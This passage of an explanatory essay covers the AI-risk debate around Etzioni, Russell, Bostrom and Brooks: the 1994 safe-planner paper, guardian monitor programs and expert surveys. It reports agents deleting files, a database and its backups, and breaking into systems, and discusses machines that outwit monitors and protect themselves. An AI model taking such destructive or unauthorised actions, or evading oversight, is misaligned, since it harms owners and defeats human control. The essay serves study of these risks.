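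Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made the same reply under their own names in November 2016, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They said the danger was a powerful optimizer pursuing objectives that people had specified, not a machine that spontaneously turns malevolent. Etzioni was arguing against the idea of a malevolent machine, which had been prominent in the newspapers, whereas Bostrom's book was about the optimizer.

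The calculator comparison also has a weakness, which LessWrong commenters pointed out: a tool can become an agent if someone runs it in a loop. If a program can answer the question "What should I do next to achieve this goal?", anyone can write a few more lines of code that give it a description of the world, carry out its answer, and ask again. The combined system then pursues the goal unattended, although nobody has given it a will or made the program more intelligent. A calculator in such a loop would only produce more sums, but a very good planner would become the kind of machine Bostrom described.

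A commenter on the same thread partly defended Etzioni, arguing that a claim that intelligence and autonomy are inseparable needs rigorous proof, which stories about paperclips did not provide. Etzioni was right that people must add the loop. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system, whatever its capability. But this makes safety depend on what developers choose, and a system that works unattended is often worth more to its owner than one that waits for approval.

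The deeper problem is that Etzioni uses "autonomy" for both the freedom to choose a goal and the freedom to act without a person's approval. A computer virus has only the second freedom. Its author chose its goal, and it does damage because nobody has to approve each copy. A weapon that launches itself also has only the second freedom, and it frightens people even though a government chose the war. Etzioni's own examples of dangerous machines are therefore machines whose goals people chose.

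In 2016, Etzioni and his father came close to saying that machines would not pursue goals of their own. In Quartz's *Ethics bots could soothe fears about AI taking control of humanity*, they wrote that AI has no intentions of its own "unless humans program those intentions in". They concluded that machines would not choose evil goals as long as people held the programming to account. But the programmers in Bostrom's paperclip story chose an incomplete goal rather than an evil one. The remaining question is whether people can write goals and limits well enough, which Etzioni had worked on more than twenty years earlier.

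### A planner that can refuse an order

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Etzioni, colleagues at the University of Washington, asked how to stop machines from harming people while obeying them. The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Asimov's robots must obey orders unless doing so would break the first law.

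Weld and Etzioni gave two examples of machines that do damage while following orders. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, then leaves spilled oil, lumps of tar and its steamroller in the path of traffic. A software agent, which they called a softbot, is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

Their method extended a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. The planner starts with a list of facts about the world, such as which files exist, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the facts it changes. It builds a plan by choosing an action that achieves part of the goal, then adding earlier actions to meet that action's conditions.

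Weld and Etzioni wanted a planner that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rules. They decided against a utility function that scores every outcome, with lost files scoring badly, because the planner would then have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, compare all of them. Their choice has a benefit they did not discuss: a planner that accepts any adequate plan and takes its list of facts as certain would stop at 32 paperclips, unlike Bostrom's machine with an order for that number.

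They wrote the rules in two forms. A "dont-disturb" condition states something the agent must never make false:

**dont-disturb(C):** if C is true at the start, C must still be true after every step of the plan.

The agent must not create new violations, but it need not repair old ones. If the condition is that all of Gore's files stay private and one is already public, the agent can leave that one public. The conditions can therefore never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Dont-disturb conditions override orders, so a softbot told to free space should refuse if it can do so only by destroying valuable files.

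A "restore" condition is weaker. It covers tidiness, such as hanging up phones and closing drawers:

Under restore(C), if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires C to be false.

A softbot may therefore decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. If it can only carry out the user's command by leaving a file uncompressed, it does so. Safety always comes before the user's command, and the command always comes before tidiness.

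### The example of the deleted paper

Weld and Etzioni worked through the disk example with a file called paper.tex. The dont-disturb condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb condition and works out when the two would conflict. Deleting paper.tex breaks the condition if the file has no copy on tape. The planner must then try one of four repairs.

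1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and can stay. Here paper.tex does exist at the start, so this repair is unavailable.
2. **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only in certain circumstances, and the planner can arrange for those circumstances not to hold. Deletion removes the file in all circumstances, so this fails too.
3. **Evade.** The planner can make sure that the other half of the condition is true. Here it adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape.
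4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free the space.

To apply the definition, suppose the disk is 93 percent full and paper.tex takes up 4 percent of it.

| | File exists | Copy on tape | Condition holds | Disk in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | yes | 93% |
| Plan A: after deleting | no | no | **no** | 89% |
| Plan B: after copying to tape | yes | yes | yes | 93% |
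| Plan B: after deleting | no | yes | yes | 89% |

Both plans satisfy the order to get below 90 percent. A planner without the condition would probably stop at plan A, which is shorter. A planner with the condition finds plan B or, if there is no tape drive, looks for other files to delete or compress.

The check itself takes little computation, growing with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the condition. But ruling out some actions may force the planner to search much longer for a safe plan, or never finish. For tidiness, the planner first finds a safe plan, then adds steps to clean up after it. It leaves any mess it cannot clean, even if a cleaner method was available in the first stage. Weld and Etzioni thought this would seldom matter, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

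Luke Muehlhauser remarked on the LessWrong thread that this had become one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, although it was not about superintelligence. Its approach addresses part of the specification problem because the rules limit what the agent may do in pursuing any goal, so people need not foresee every bad goal or rewrite the rules for each new order. The philosopher Robert Trumbull has since argued for something similar. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, he wrote in *An ethicist's take* (Trumbull, 2026) that companies should decide in advance what an agent may not treat as a tool.

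But somebody still has to write the rules, and a rule can be as incomplete as a goal. Suppose the softbot's list of actions includes emptying a file, which removes its contents but keeps its name. Emptying paper.tex would free disk space and satisfy the condition, since the file would still exist, but the paper would be lost. Nothing in the rule would make the planner choose the plan with the tape instead. As with the airport car, an engineer can fix this gap but not every gap like it.

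Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their planner assumed complete and correct knowledge of a world in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They asked whether the conditions they gave the planner were the right way to represent harm, and how to handle acceptable losses, such as breaking eggs to make an omelet. They also left aside most of Asimov's clause about inaction, because an agent with a duty to prevent harm might ignore useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

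### Common sense and the hard drive

Etzioni told nearly the same story in the Stevens lecture. He asked the audience to imagine telling a voice assistant on his laptop, such as Alexa or Cortana, to reduce his hard drive usage. The assistant reports that it has finished, and when he asks what it did, it explains that it deleted a 15-gigabyte dataset that took him years to assemble and had no backup, along with a funding proposal and every copy of it.

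This is an office version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, and the assistant's only goal is the one its owner gave it. On this point Etzioni agreed with Dietterich and Horvitz. He also used the story to argue against simply programming Asimov's laws into a machine. The laws depend on the notion of harm, and recognizing harm takes common sense, which he said had been among the hardest things to give a computer. In his view, no machine of 2017 had "even a modicum" of it. He illustrated the point with a picture of a man washing his car in the rain.

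On this diagnosis, the assistant deletes the dataset because it does not know that years of work matter more than disk space. In 1994 the remedy was to write down in advance what mattered. By 2017 Etzioni was saying that machines lacked general knowledge of the world, which nobody can write down condition by condition. That account of the difficulty is more realistic, but it replaced a method that worked in a small domain with a capability that did not yet exist.

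It also leaves open what happens when machines acquire the knowledge. In April 2026 an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task and, while trying to fix it, deleted a company's database and all of its backups. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) lists this with two other cases in which an agent completed its task against its controllers' intentions. AI systems in 2026 have far more knowledge of files and backups than any assistant had in 2017, so ignorance alone is a less convincing explanation for such failures.

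### An off switch and guardian programs

Etzioni did not want to wait for common sense. In a September 2017 New York Times article, which The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprinted, he wrote that any AI must have an "impregnable 'off switch'". This demand is hard to reconcile with the calculator comparison. An off switch needs to be impregnable only if something might interfere with it. A calculator never would, though by Bostrom's argument a machine with an ordinary goal might. Other researchers were already studying how to build machines that let people switch them off.

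His other safeguard was AI Guardians, programs that would monitor other programs. The Etzionis proposed them in a set of articles that included *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016). They argued that people could not monitor AI systems alone because the systems keep learning after release and may stray from their programmers' guidelines, are often too complicated for anyone to inspect, and make many choices without human input. One example was automatic emergency braking, which sometimes stopped cars for no good reason and prevented drivers from steering away.

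The Etzionis did not think that a learning system would develop goals of its own, but they did think that it might end up with behavior nobody had chosen. This considerably qualifies the claim that machines only do what people set them to do. Their example was a driverless car that learns from other traffic and may learn to speed, because human drivers often do. A guardian program called a monitor would keep the car within the law.

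They described several other kinds. An interrogator would work out why a fleet of drones kept crashing, and an auditor would check the treatment recommendations of a hospital's software. An ethics bot would infer a person's values from their past behavior and pass them on to the machines they own. It might tell a financial program to invest only in environmentally responsible companies.

An ethics bot is an early proposal for closing the specification gap by learning what people want instead of asking them to write it down. As the speeding car illustrates, what people do is an imperfect guide to what they think is right. The Etzionis reduced this problem by limiting ethics bots to choices that the law leaves to individuals, such as whether to give to charity. Other guardians would enforce the law.

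A guardian can stop a car from speeding because someone has written down the speed limit. Nobody had written down that Etzioni's dataset mattered, so a guardian watching the hard drive would need either a rule like the one in the 1994 paper or the common sense that the assistant lacked. The Etzionis suggested research on both formal rules like those from 1994 and programs that could learn from collections of ethical and legal dilemmas marked with the desired answers.

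They also thought a guardian need not be smarter than the system it watches, and compared it to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. A guardian must only be capable enough that the other system cannot outwit it. This seems reasonable for a car or a loan program. The comparison fails for the machines Bostrom had in mind, because they could look for ways past a guardian, which an electric current cannot do with a breaker.

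The Etzionis suggested adding more layers of oversight above the guardians, with people as the final authority. In the 2017 article they wrote that they knew of no way to build a perfect system. They wanted people to be able to shut down both the working systems and the guardians, and to let a driverless car speed when its passenger is seriously ill. In 2016 Etzioni told Scientific American that guardians were "very much a vision at this point".

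### Three rules for people who use AI

The rest of the New York Times article concerned law. Etzioni opposed slowing AI research, partly because he thought China would overtake the United States, and partly because the field was too shapeless to regulate. He wanted to regulate what AI systems do in the world, such as driving cars, and offered three rules in place of Asimov's:

1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
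2. An AI system must disclose that it is not human.
3. An AI system must not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from its source.

He illustrated the disclosure rule with Jill Watson, a program that students mistook for a person when it worked as a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech in 2016. His examples for the confidentiality rule were smart speakers, a talking Barbie doll and housecleaning robots that map people's homes. In the Stevens lecture a month later he added a fourth rule, that AI should avoid bias, explaining that a learning system can amplify the bias in its training data.

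Only the rule about obeying the law bears on the specification problem, because it makes people responsible for what their instructions leave out. Etzioni wanted the law changed so that "My A.I. did it" would be no excuse, even when people claimed they could not understand or anticipate what the system did. That liability gives owners a strong reason to think harder about their instructions, test the system, and limit what it can reach.

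Liability works well for crashes and deleted files, where a court can assess the damage and someone can pay for it. It does little for the accident Bostrom feared, because no court may survive to hear a claim. Etzioni regarded that case as science fiction and did not intend the rules for it, and he called them "far from complete".

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, thought that confidentiality mattered most in the long term and would be hardest to keep. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that the newspaper did not print, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that people will get the full benefit of AI only if it knows all about them and the people they deal with. Etzioni's own proposals face the same conflict between confidentiality and usefulness, since an ethics bot learns its owner's values by reading the owner's files.

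## Did surveys show that AI experts saw no threat?

Etzioni also tried to counter the alarm with a poll of senior AI researchers, which he reported in "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", published in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. But he had asked them only when superintelligence would arrive. Other researchers asked about danger, either earlier or that same year. Their respondents mostly expected advanced AI to turn out well, though they also put the chance of catastrophe higher than most people would accept for a bridge or an airliner.

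### Etzioni's poll

Bostrom's book cited surveys of AI researchers about when machines would match people. According to Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Etzioni suspected that those surveys had reached unusually optimistic forecasters. So in March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with long records of important work in the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied. The percentages below come from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

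| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks, so the poll did reach leading figures.

Etzioni based his headline on the sum of the last two rows, the 92.5 percent of Fellows who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". That conclusion follows only if nothing more than 25 years away can be a threat. Otherwise, only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" had ruled out danger from superintelligence. The other 60 estimated when it would arrive, which doesn't show whether they thought it would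 be dangerous, since someone could expect it in 80 years and still think it deadly.

The question was also a poor measure of timing. Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, called it "rather ambiguous" because it left unclear how sure a respondent had to be. A Fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw no chance before 2500 could both reasonably tick "more than 25 years". Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if he had offered it. Some Fellows' written comments support him, including one quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*: "Centuries most likely. But not never." But nobody can tell from the totals how many of the 54 agreed.

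Etzioni's own view was milder than his headline. In the same interview, he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years, but not urgent. AI Impacts later cited the article under a softer title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which the poll doesn't support either.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine that November. They objected mainly that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom, had not asked anyone about danger. In their account, Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

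Russell also offered himself as a counterexample. He had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about superintelligence among the experts who saw no threat. Etzioni would have counted Bostrom the same way, since Bostrom had written that the dates in his own survey left too little probability on late arrival. Whatever the other Fellows believed, Etzioni could not soundly infer from a late forecast that an expert was unworried.

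Dafoe and Russell then defended concern about distant risks, writing that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's book did not depend on superintelligence being close, as he had said in it. As a warning about confident experts, they added that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. The example shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about his own subject, but it is a single case, and critics of AI could cite the many technologies that arrived decades late or not at all.

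Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They also noted that his results agreed with Bostrom's, and that he could as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable." Their headline is a joke about loose headlines, and "inevitable" also overstates what the respondents said.

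After their reply, Etzioni still has one reasonable point, that the date of a danger affects how much work it deserves today. The size of that effect depends on how long the safety research would take, which Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about.

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears below the reply on the MIT Technology Review page. He began by apologizing for quoting an anonymous Fellow who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had graciously accepted the apology by email. He thought everyone also agreed that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, which he said his article had provided, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the complaint that his data concerned only timing, or the misreading of Russell's answer. On the remaining disagreements he wrote that "time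 will tell". A later section compares the forecasts with what happened.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Dafoe and Russell cited a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Each respondent named the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents were then asked to assume that the machine existed and divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

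The answers on danger varied a good deal between the four groups that Müller and Bostrom had approached.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
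| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The widely repeated result, that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome, comes from the bottom row. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, and the largest group had attended a conference on building general intelligence. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted people already interested in it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

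Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether people like Dreyfus had skewed the results by not responding. They emailed 28 non-respondents to press them for answers, and three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues had. This doesn't suggest that skeptics had stayed out of the survey, but three people are far too few to settle the question.

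Etzioni therefore had some reason to distrust the overall figures. Walsh made the same criticism and tested it in early 2017 by surveying 200 authors from two leading AI conferences. Their median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level machines was 2061, more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's. The median for 548 readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's.

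A better sample, however, lowers the estimated danger without eliminating it. The 29 highly cited researchers still put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five on average, so as a group they did see a threat. Dafoe and Russell relied on this group without mentioning its size, and more than half of 29 people may be as few as 15. An average can also hide a split between a few very worried people and many calm ones. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives only averages for this question, although they also put the raw data online.

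Both camps had been using such polls for years. Muehlhauser opened his 2014 World Economic Forum article with the answers from the most-cited group. Müller and Bostrom describe a much older poll from the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America and asked about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

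### Russell's argument put to machine-learning researchers

In May and June 2016, a few weeks after Etzioni's poll, another team asked AI researchers about a version of the specification problem. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352, or 21 percent, replied. Dafoe was on the team, and the paper thanks Bostrom for inspiring the work, so the survey did not come from neutral observers. But the team took more care over sampling than Müller and Bostrom had, leaving the subject out of the invitation and offering money for completing the survey.

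AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the text that respondents read, a shortened version of a 2014 piece by Russell for the Edge website. Russell's concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", with quality measured by a utility function. He argued, as Muehlhauser had, that human values are hard to pin down and that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources to succeed in its "assigned task".

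He then gave a mathematical reason why an incomplete objective is dangerous. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program might plan a 100-acre farm to maximize tonnes of wheat, at 3 tonnes an acre. The two variables are acres of wheat and acres of woodland, but the objective depends only on the wheat. The best plan is therefore 100 acres of wheat, which yields 300 tonnes and leaves no woodland. An owner who wanted to keep ten acres of woods would have to specify that to the program.

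Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Dietterich and Horvitz had also used the apprentice to illustrate this failure. Russell originally wrote that the human designer presumably specifies the utility function, but the survey replaced that clause with an ellipsis. Respondents therefore did not read that a person had written the goal, although "assigned task" and "what you ask for" still suggest it. The original wording is relevant to the later criticism that AI-risk arguments assume a programmed goal.

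Respondents judged whether the argument points to an important problem. They also rated how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI.

| Question | Lowest answer | | Middle | | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
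| Value of work today | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | Same: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
| Difficulty | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | Same: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on in 2016 than other problems. The Slate Star Codex review described this as puzzling and suggested that many researchers accepted the argument without acting on it, much as people agree that they ought to give more to charity. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who expects powerful machines in fifty years may reasonably think that the problem is real and that researchers will be better placed to solve it later. Etzioni's remarks to Carmichael came close to this position.

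These answers come closest to the specification reading. They show that most of these researchers took badly chosen objectives seriously, but not that they expected a superintelligent machine to pursue one. Someone thinking of the airport car, the deleted dataset or the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner could agree with Russell, and so could someone who feared extinction.

Grace and colleagues asked a separate question about catastrophe. Like Müller and Bostrom, they had respondents assume human-level machines and divide 100 percent among five outcomes, but they defined such machines more strictly, as doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probabilities were 25 percent for a good outcome, 20 percent for an extremely good one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, with human extinction as the example. At least half of the respondents therefore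 gave something like extinction at least a 5 percent chance. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority than it did, and 12 percent wanted a lower one.

They also asked what outsiders misunderstand about AI. Seventy-four people answered, and the most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that the public underestimates how far away general intelligence is. Only five objected to the idea that AI will go outside its programming, and four to people who wrongly equate intelligence with something else. So more of these researchers objected to the fears because of timing than because of Etzioni's argument about intelligence and autonomy.

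However, the respondents' dates depended heavily on how the question was worded and who answered it. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years. Others, asked when machines could do every occupation, gave 122 years, although a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A single question about dates, put to one group of senior researchers, is therefore weak evidence.

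The sample Grace and colleagues obtained was also biased, because they heard mostly from the field's younger members, whereas Etzioni had polled its elders. The people who replied had fewer citations than those who did not, and had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years on average against 11.1.

### The same question in 2023

In October 2023 Katja Grace's team repeated the survey with almost identical questions, writing to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 answered. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 41 percent called Russell's problem very important and 13 percent put it among the most important in the field, a total of 54 percent, up from 39 percent in 2016. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33 to 57 percent, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work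 on. Some of the change may come from the broader group of authors.

The response rate was 15 percent, and worried people might have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace checks for this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, was 5 percent, the same as the whole sample's. People with so little interest in the subject seem unlikely to have answered out of alarm. Grace doesn't treat the numbers as reliable forecasts, but she argues that they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her team surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

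Researchers can worry about extinction without it being their greatest concern. Karanam, writing about a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reports that the answers to "What worries you most about AI?" were very different from the headlines about existential threats. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8 percent of experts, followed by the concentration of power, at 23.5 percent. Both surveys asked for respondents' greatest concerns, and the 2026 study looked only five years ahead, so a risk could miss an expert's top three because it seemed distant or less pressing than three others.

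## What did Brooks's "Seven Deadly Sins" essay say about misaligned machines?

Rodney Brooks was among the Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll, but he explained his views much more fully in his own writing. His November 2014 Robohub post, which told people to relax, was about machines that intend harm. He mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that people can't be trusted to run things and starts killing them. He thought it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in "the next few hundred years".

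Brooks argued that malevolence takes a great deal of ability. An evil machine would need its own intentions, enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or other tools good enough to outmaneuver them. He did not expect any of this to come from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large collections of examples. A network could tell whether a picture showed a cat without any understanding that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. Aircraft had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do, and he expected AI with a will of its own to be much harder. With spectacular luck, he wrote, thirty years of work might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

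Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts and non-experts alike tended to predict it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. He concluded that they were all guessing. That is a fair reading, but it also weakens his own forecast that human-level AI is centuries away.

The post did not discuss a machine that means no harm but has the wrong goal. Brooks came close when he described the Roomba, his old company's robot vacuum cleaner. It detects the noise of dirt in its suction system and circles the spot until the noise drops below a preset level. It treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of houses or of cleaning them for somebody. Brooks offered this as evidence that robots are far too simple to be wicked. But the Roomba also pursues quiet suction as a stand-in for what its owners want, with no notion of what that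 is. This is harmless in a vacuum cleaner, but Bostrom's paperclip machine is just as indifferent to people and enormously more capable. A commenter on the forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* noticed the omission but thought some of Brooks's arguments would also apply to paperclip makers.

Brooks (2015) wrote *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* in response to a question the Edge website put to its contributors. He argued that people see a machine perform one task well, such as playing chess or captioning a photo of a baby, and wrongly assume it knows everything a person who could do that task would know. He compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives are imminent.

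### Four predictions

Brooks (2017) discussed the machine with the wrong goal in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, a September essay responding to two news stories from the same two days. One was Etzioni's New York Times article on regulating AI, which Brooks praised. The other was a MarketWatch report that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. The report seemed to say that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000, and Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs.

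He sorted the predictions he objected to into four cases and gave each a letter.

- **A. Artificial general intelligence (AGI).** People build autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. Brooks thought this was possible in principle and had gone into the field to attempt it. But research seemed stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier, and he wondered whether humans were smart enough to solve them.
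- **B. The singularity.** A machine with goals becomes better at AI research than people are, and AI then takes off by itself. Brooks compared belief in this to a religion. In 2017, he wrote, no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. After thirty years of study, researchers still could not fully simulate a worm with 302 neurons.
- **C. Misaligned values.** Machines become superhuman at getting things done in a complex world but do not share human values, which causes "all sorts of problems".
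- **D. Machines that hate us.** Machines take an active dislike to people and decide to destroy them. Brooks called this "even wronger than case C".

In 2014 Brooks had not separated machines with misaligned goals (case C) from malicious ones (case D). The people he was arguing with already made that distinction. Stuart Russell had drawn it with Dafoe in 2016, and *Defining Intelligence* (Russell 2017) repeated that the danger was a competent machine with a bad objective, not a hateful one. Brooks and Russell therefore agreed about case D, and their dispute was over case C.

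### Seven mistakes

Most of the essay describes seven mistakes that lead people to these predictions. Brooks (2017) labeled each heading with the letters of the cases where he thought the mistake did the most damage.

1. **Over- and underestimating (A, B, C, D).** The futurist Roy Amara observed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The United States began launching satellites for its Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1978 so that its forces could place bombs precisely. The government nearly canceled the program several times, and the military did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. By 2017 GPS guided aircraft, helped to synchronize the electrical grid and told farmers which seed to plant where.
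2. **Imagining magic (B, C, D).** Brooks imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not explain it, so he could not guess its limits either. He might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks said that people kept telling him he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, and that this was no argument, because nobody can refute a claim about something with no known limits.
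3. **Performance versus competence (A, B, C).** Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer the questions.
4. **Suitcase words (A, B).** The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used this name for words that hold many meanings. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and machine learning resembles neither, but people hear "learning" and picture a human learner.
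5. **Exponentials (A, and B several times over).** A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and its storage doubled every year to reach 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year held 256. Growth stopped once a pocket device could hold anyone's whole music collection, because customers no longer needed more.
6. **Hollywood scenarios (C, D).** Films often add one new technology to an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, the detective phones a robot who is almost indistinguishable from a human being, and he does it from a coin-operated pay phone.
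7. **Speed of deployment (B, C, D).** A website can change its software every hour, but equipment lasts for decades. Factories in 2017 still depended on programmable logic controllers, devices introduced in 1968 that imitate electrical relays, and Tesla was hiring technicians to work on them. A self-driving van had covered 20 kilometers of German freeway in 1987, and thirty years later driverless cars were still not in wide use.

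Brooks saw five of the seven mistakes in predictions about misaligned values: over- and underestimating, imagining magic, performance versus competence, Hollywood scenarios and speed of deployment. He saw six in predictions about the singularity, and four each in those about AGI and hateful machines. He added that all seven affect every case to some degree.

In the comments below the essay, Brooks wrote that part of the list came from a disagreement with Sam Harris, who had given a TED talk about losing control of AI. Brooks argued with Harris before the talk, then took notes in the audience and counted six fundamental errors. Two of them, magic and Hollywood plots, helped inspire the essay.

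### The airline advertisements

Brooks began his discussion of misaligned values by conceding that "there could be versions of this that are true". For example, after he bought an airline ticket, the web pages he visited filled with ads for tickets to the same city. He called this clearly dumb and blamed "poorly designed evaluation functions" in the programs that place the ads. Brooks was describing the specification problem, in the form of badly chosen objective functions, in widely used software.

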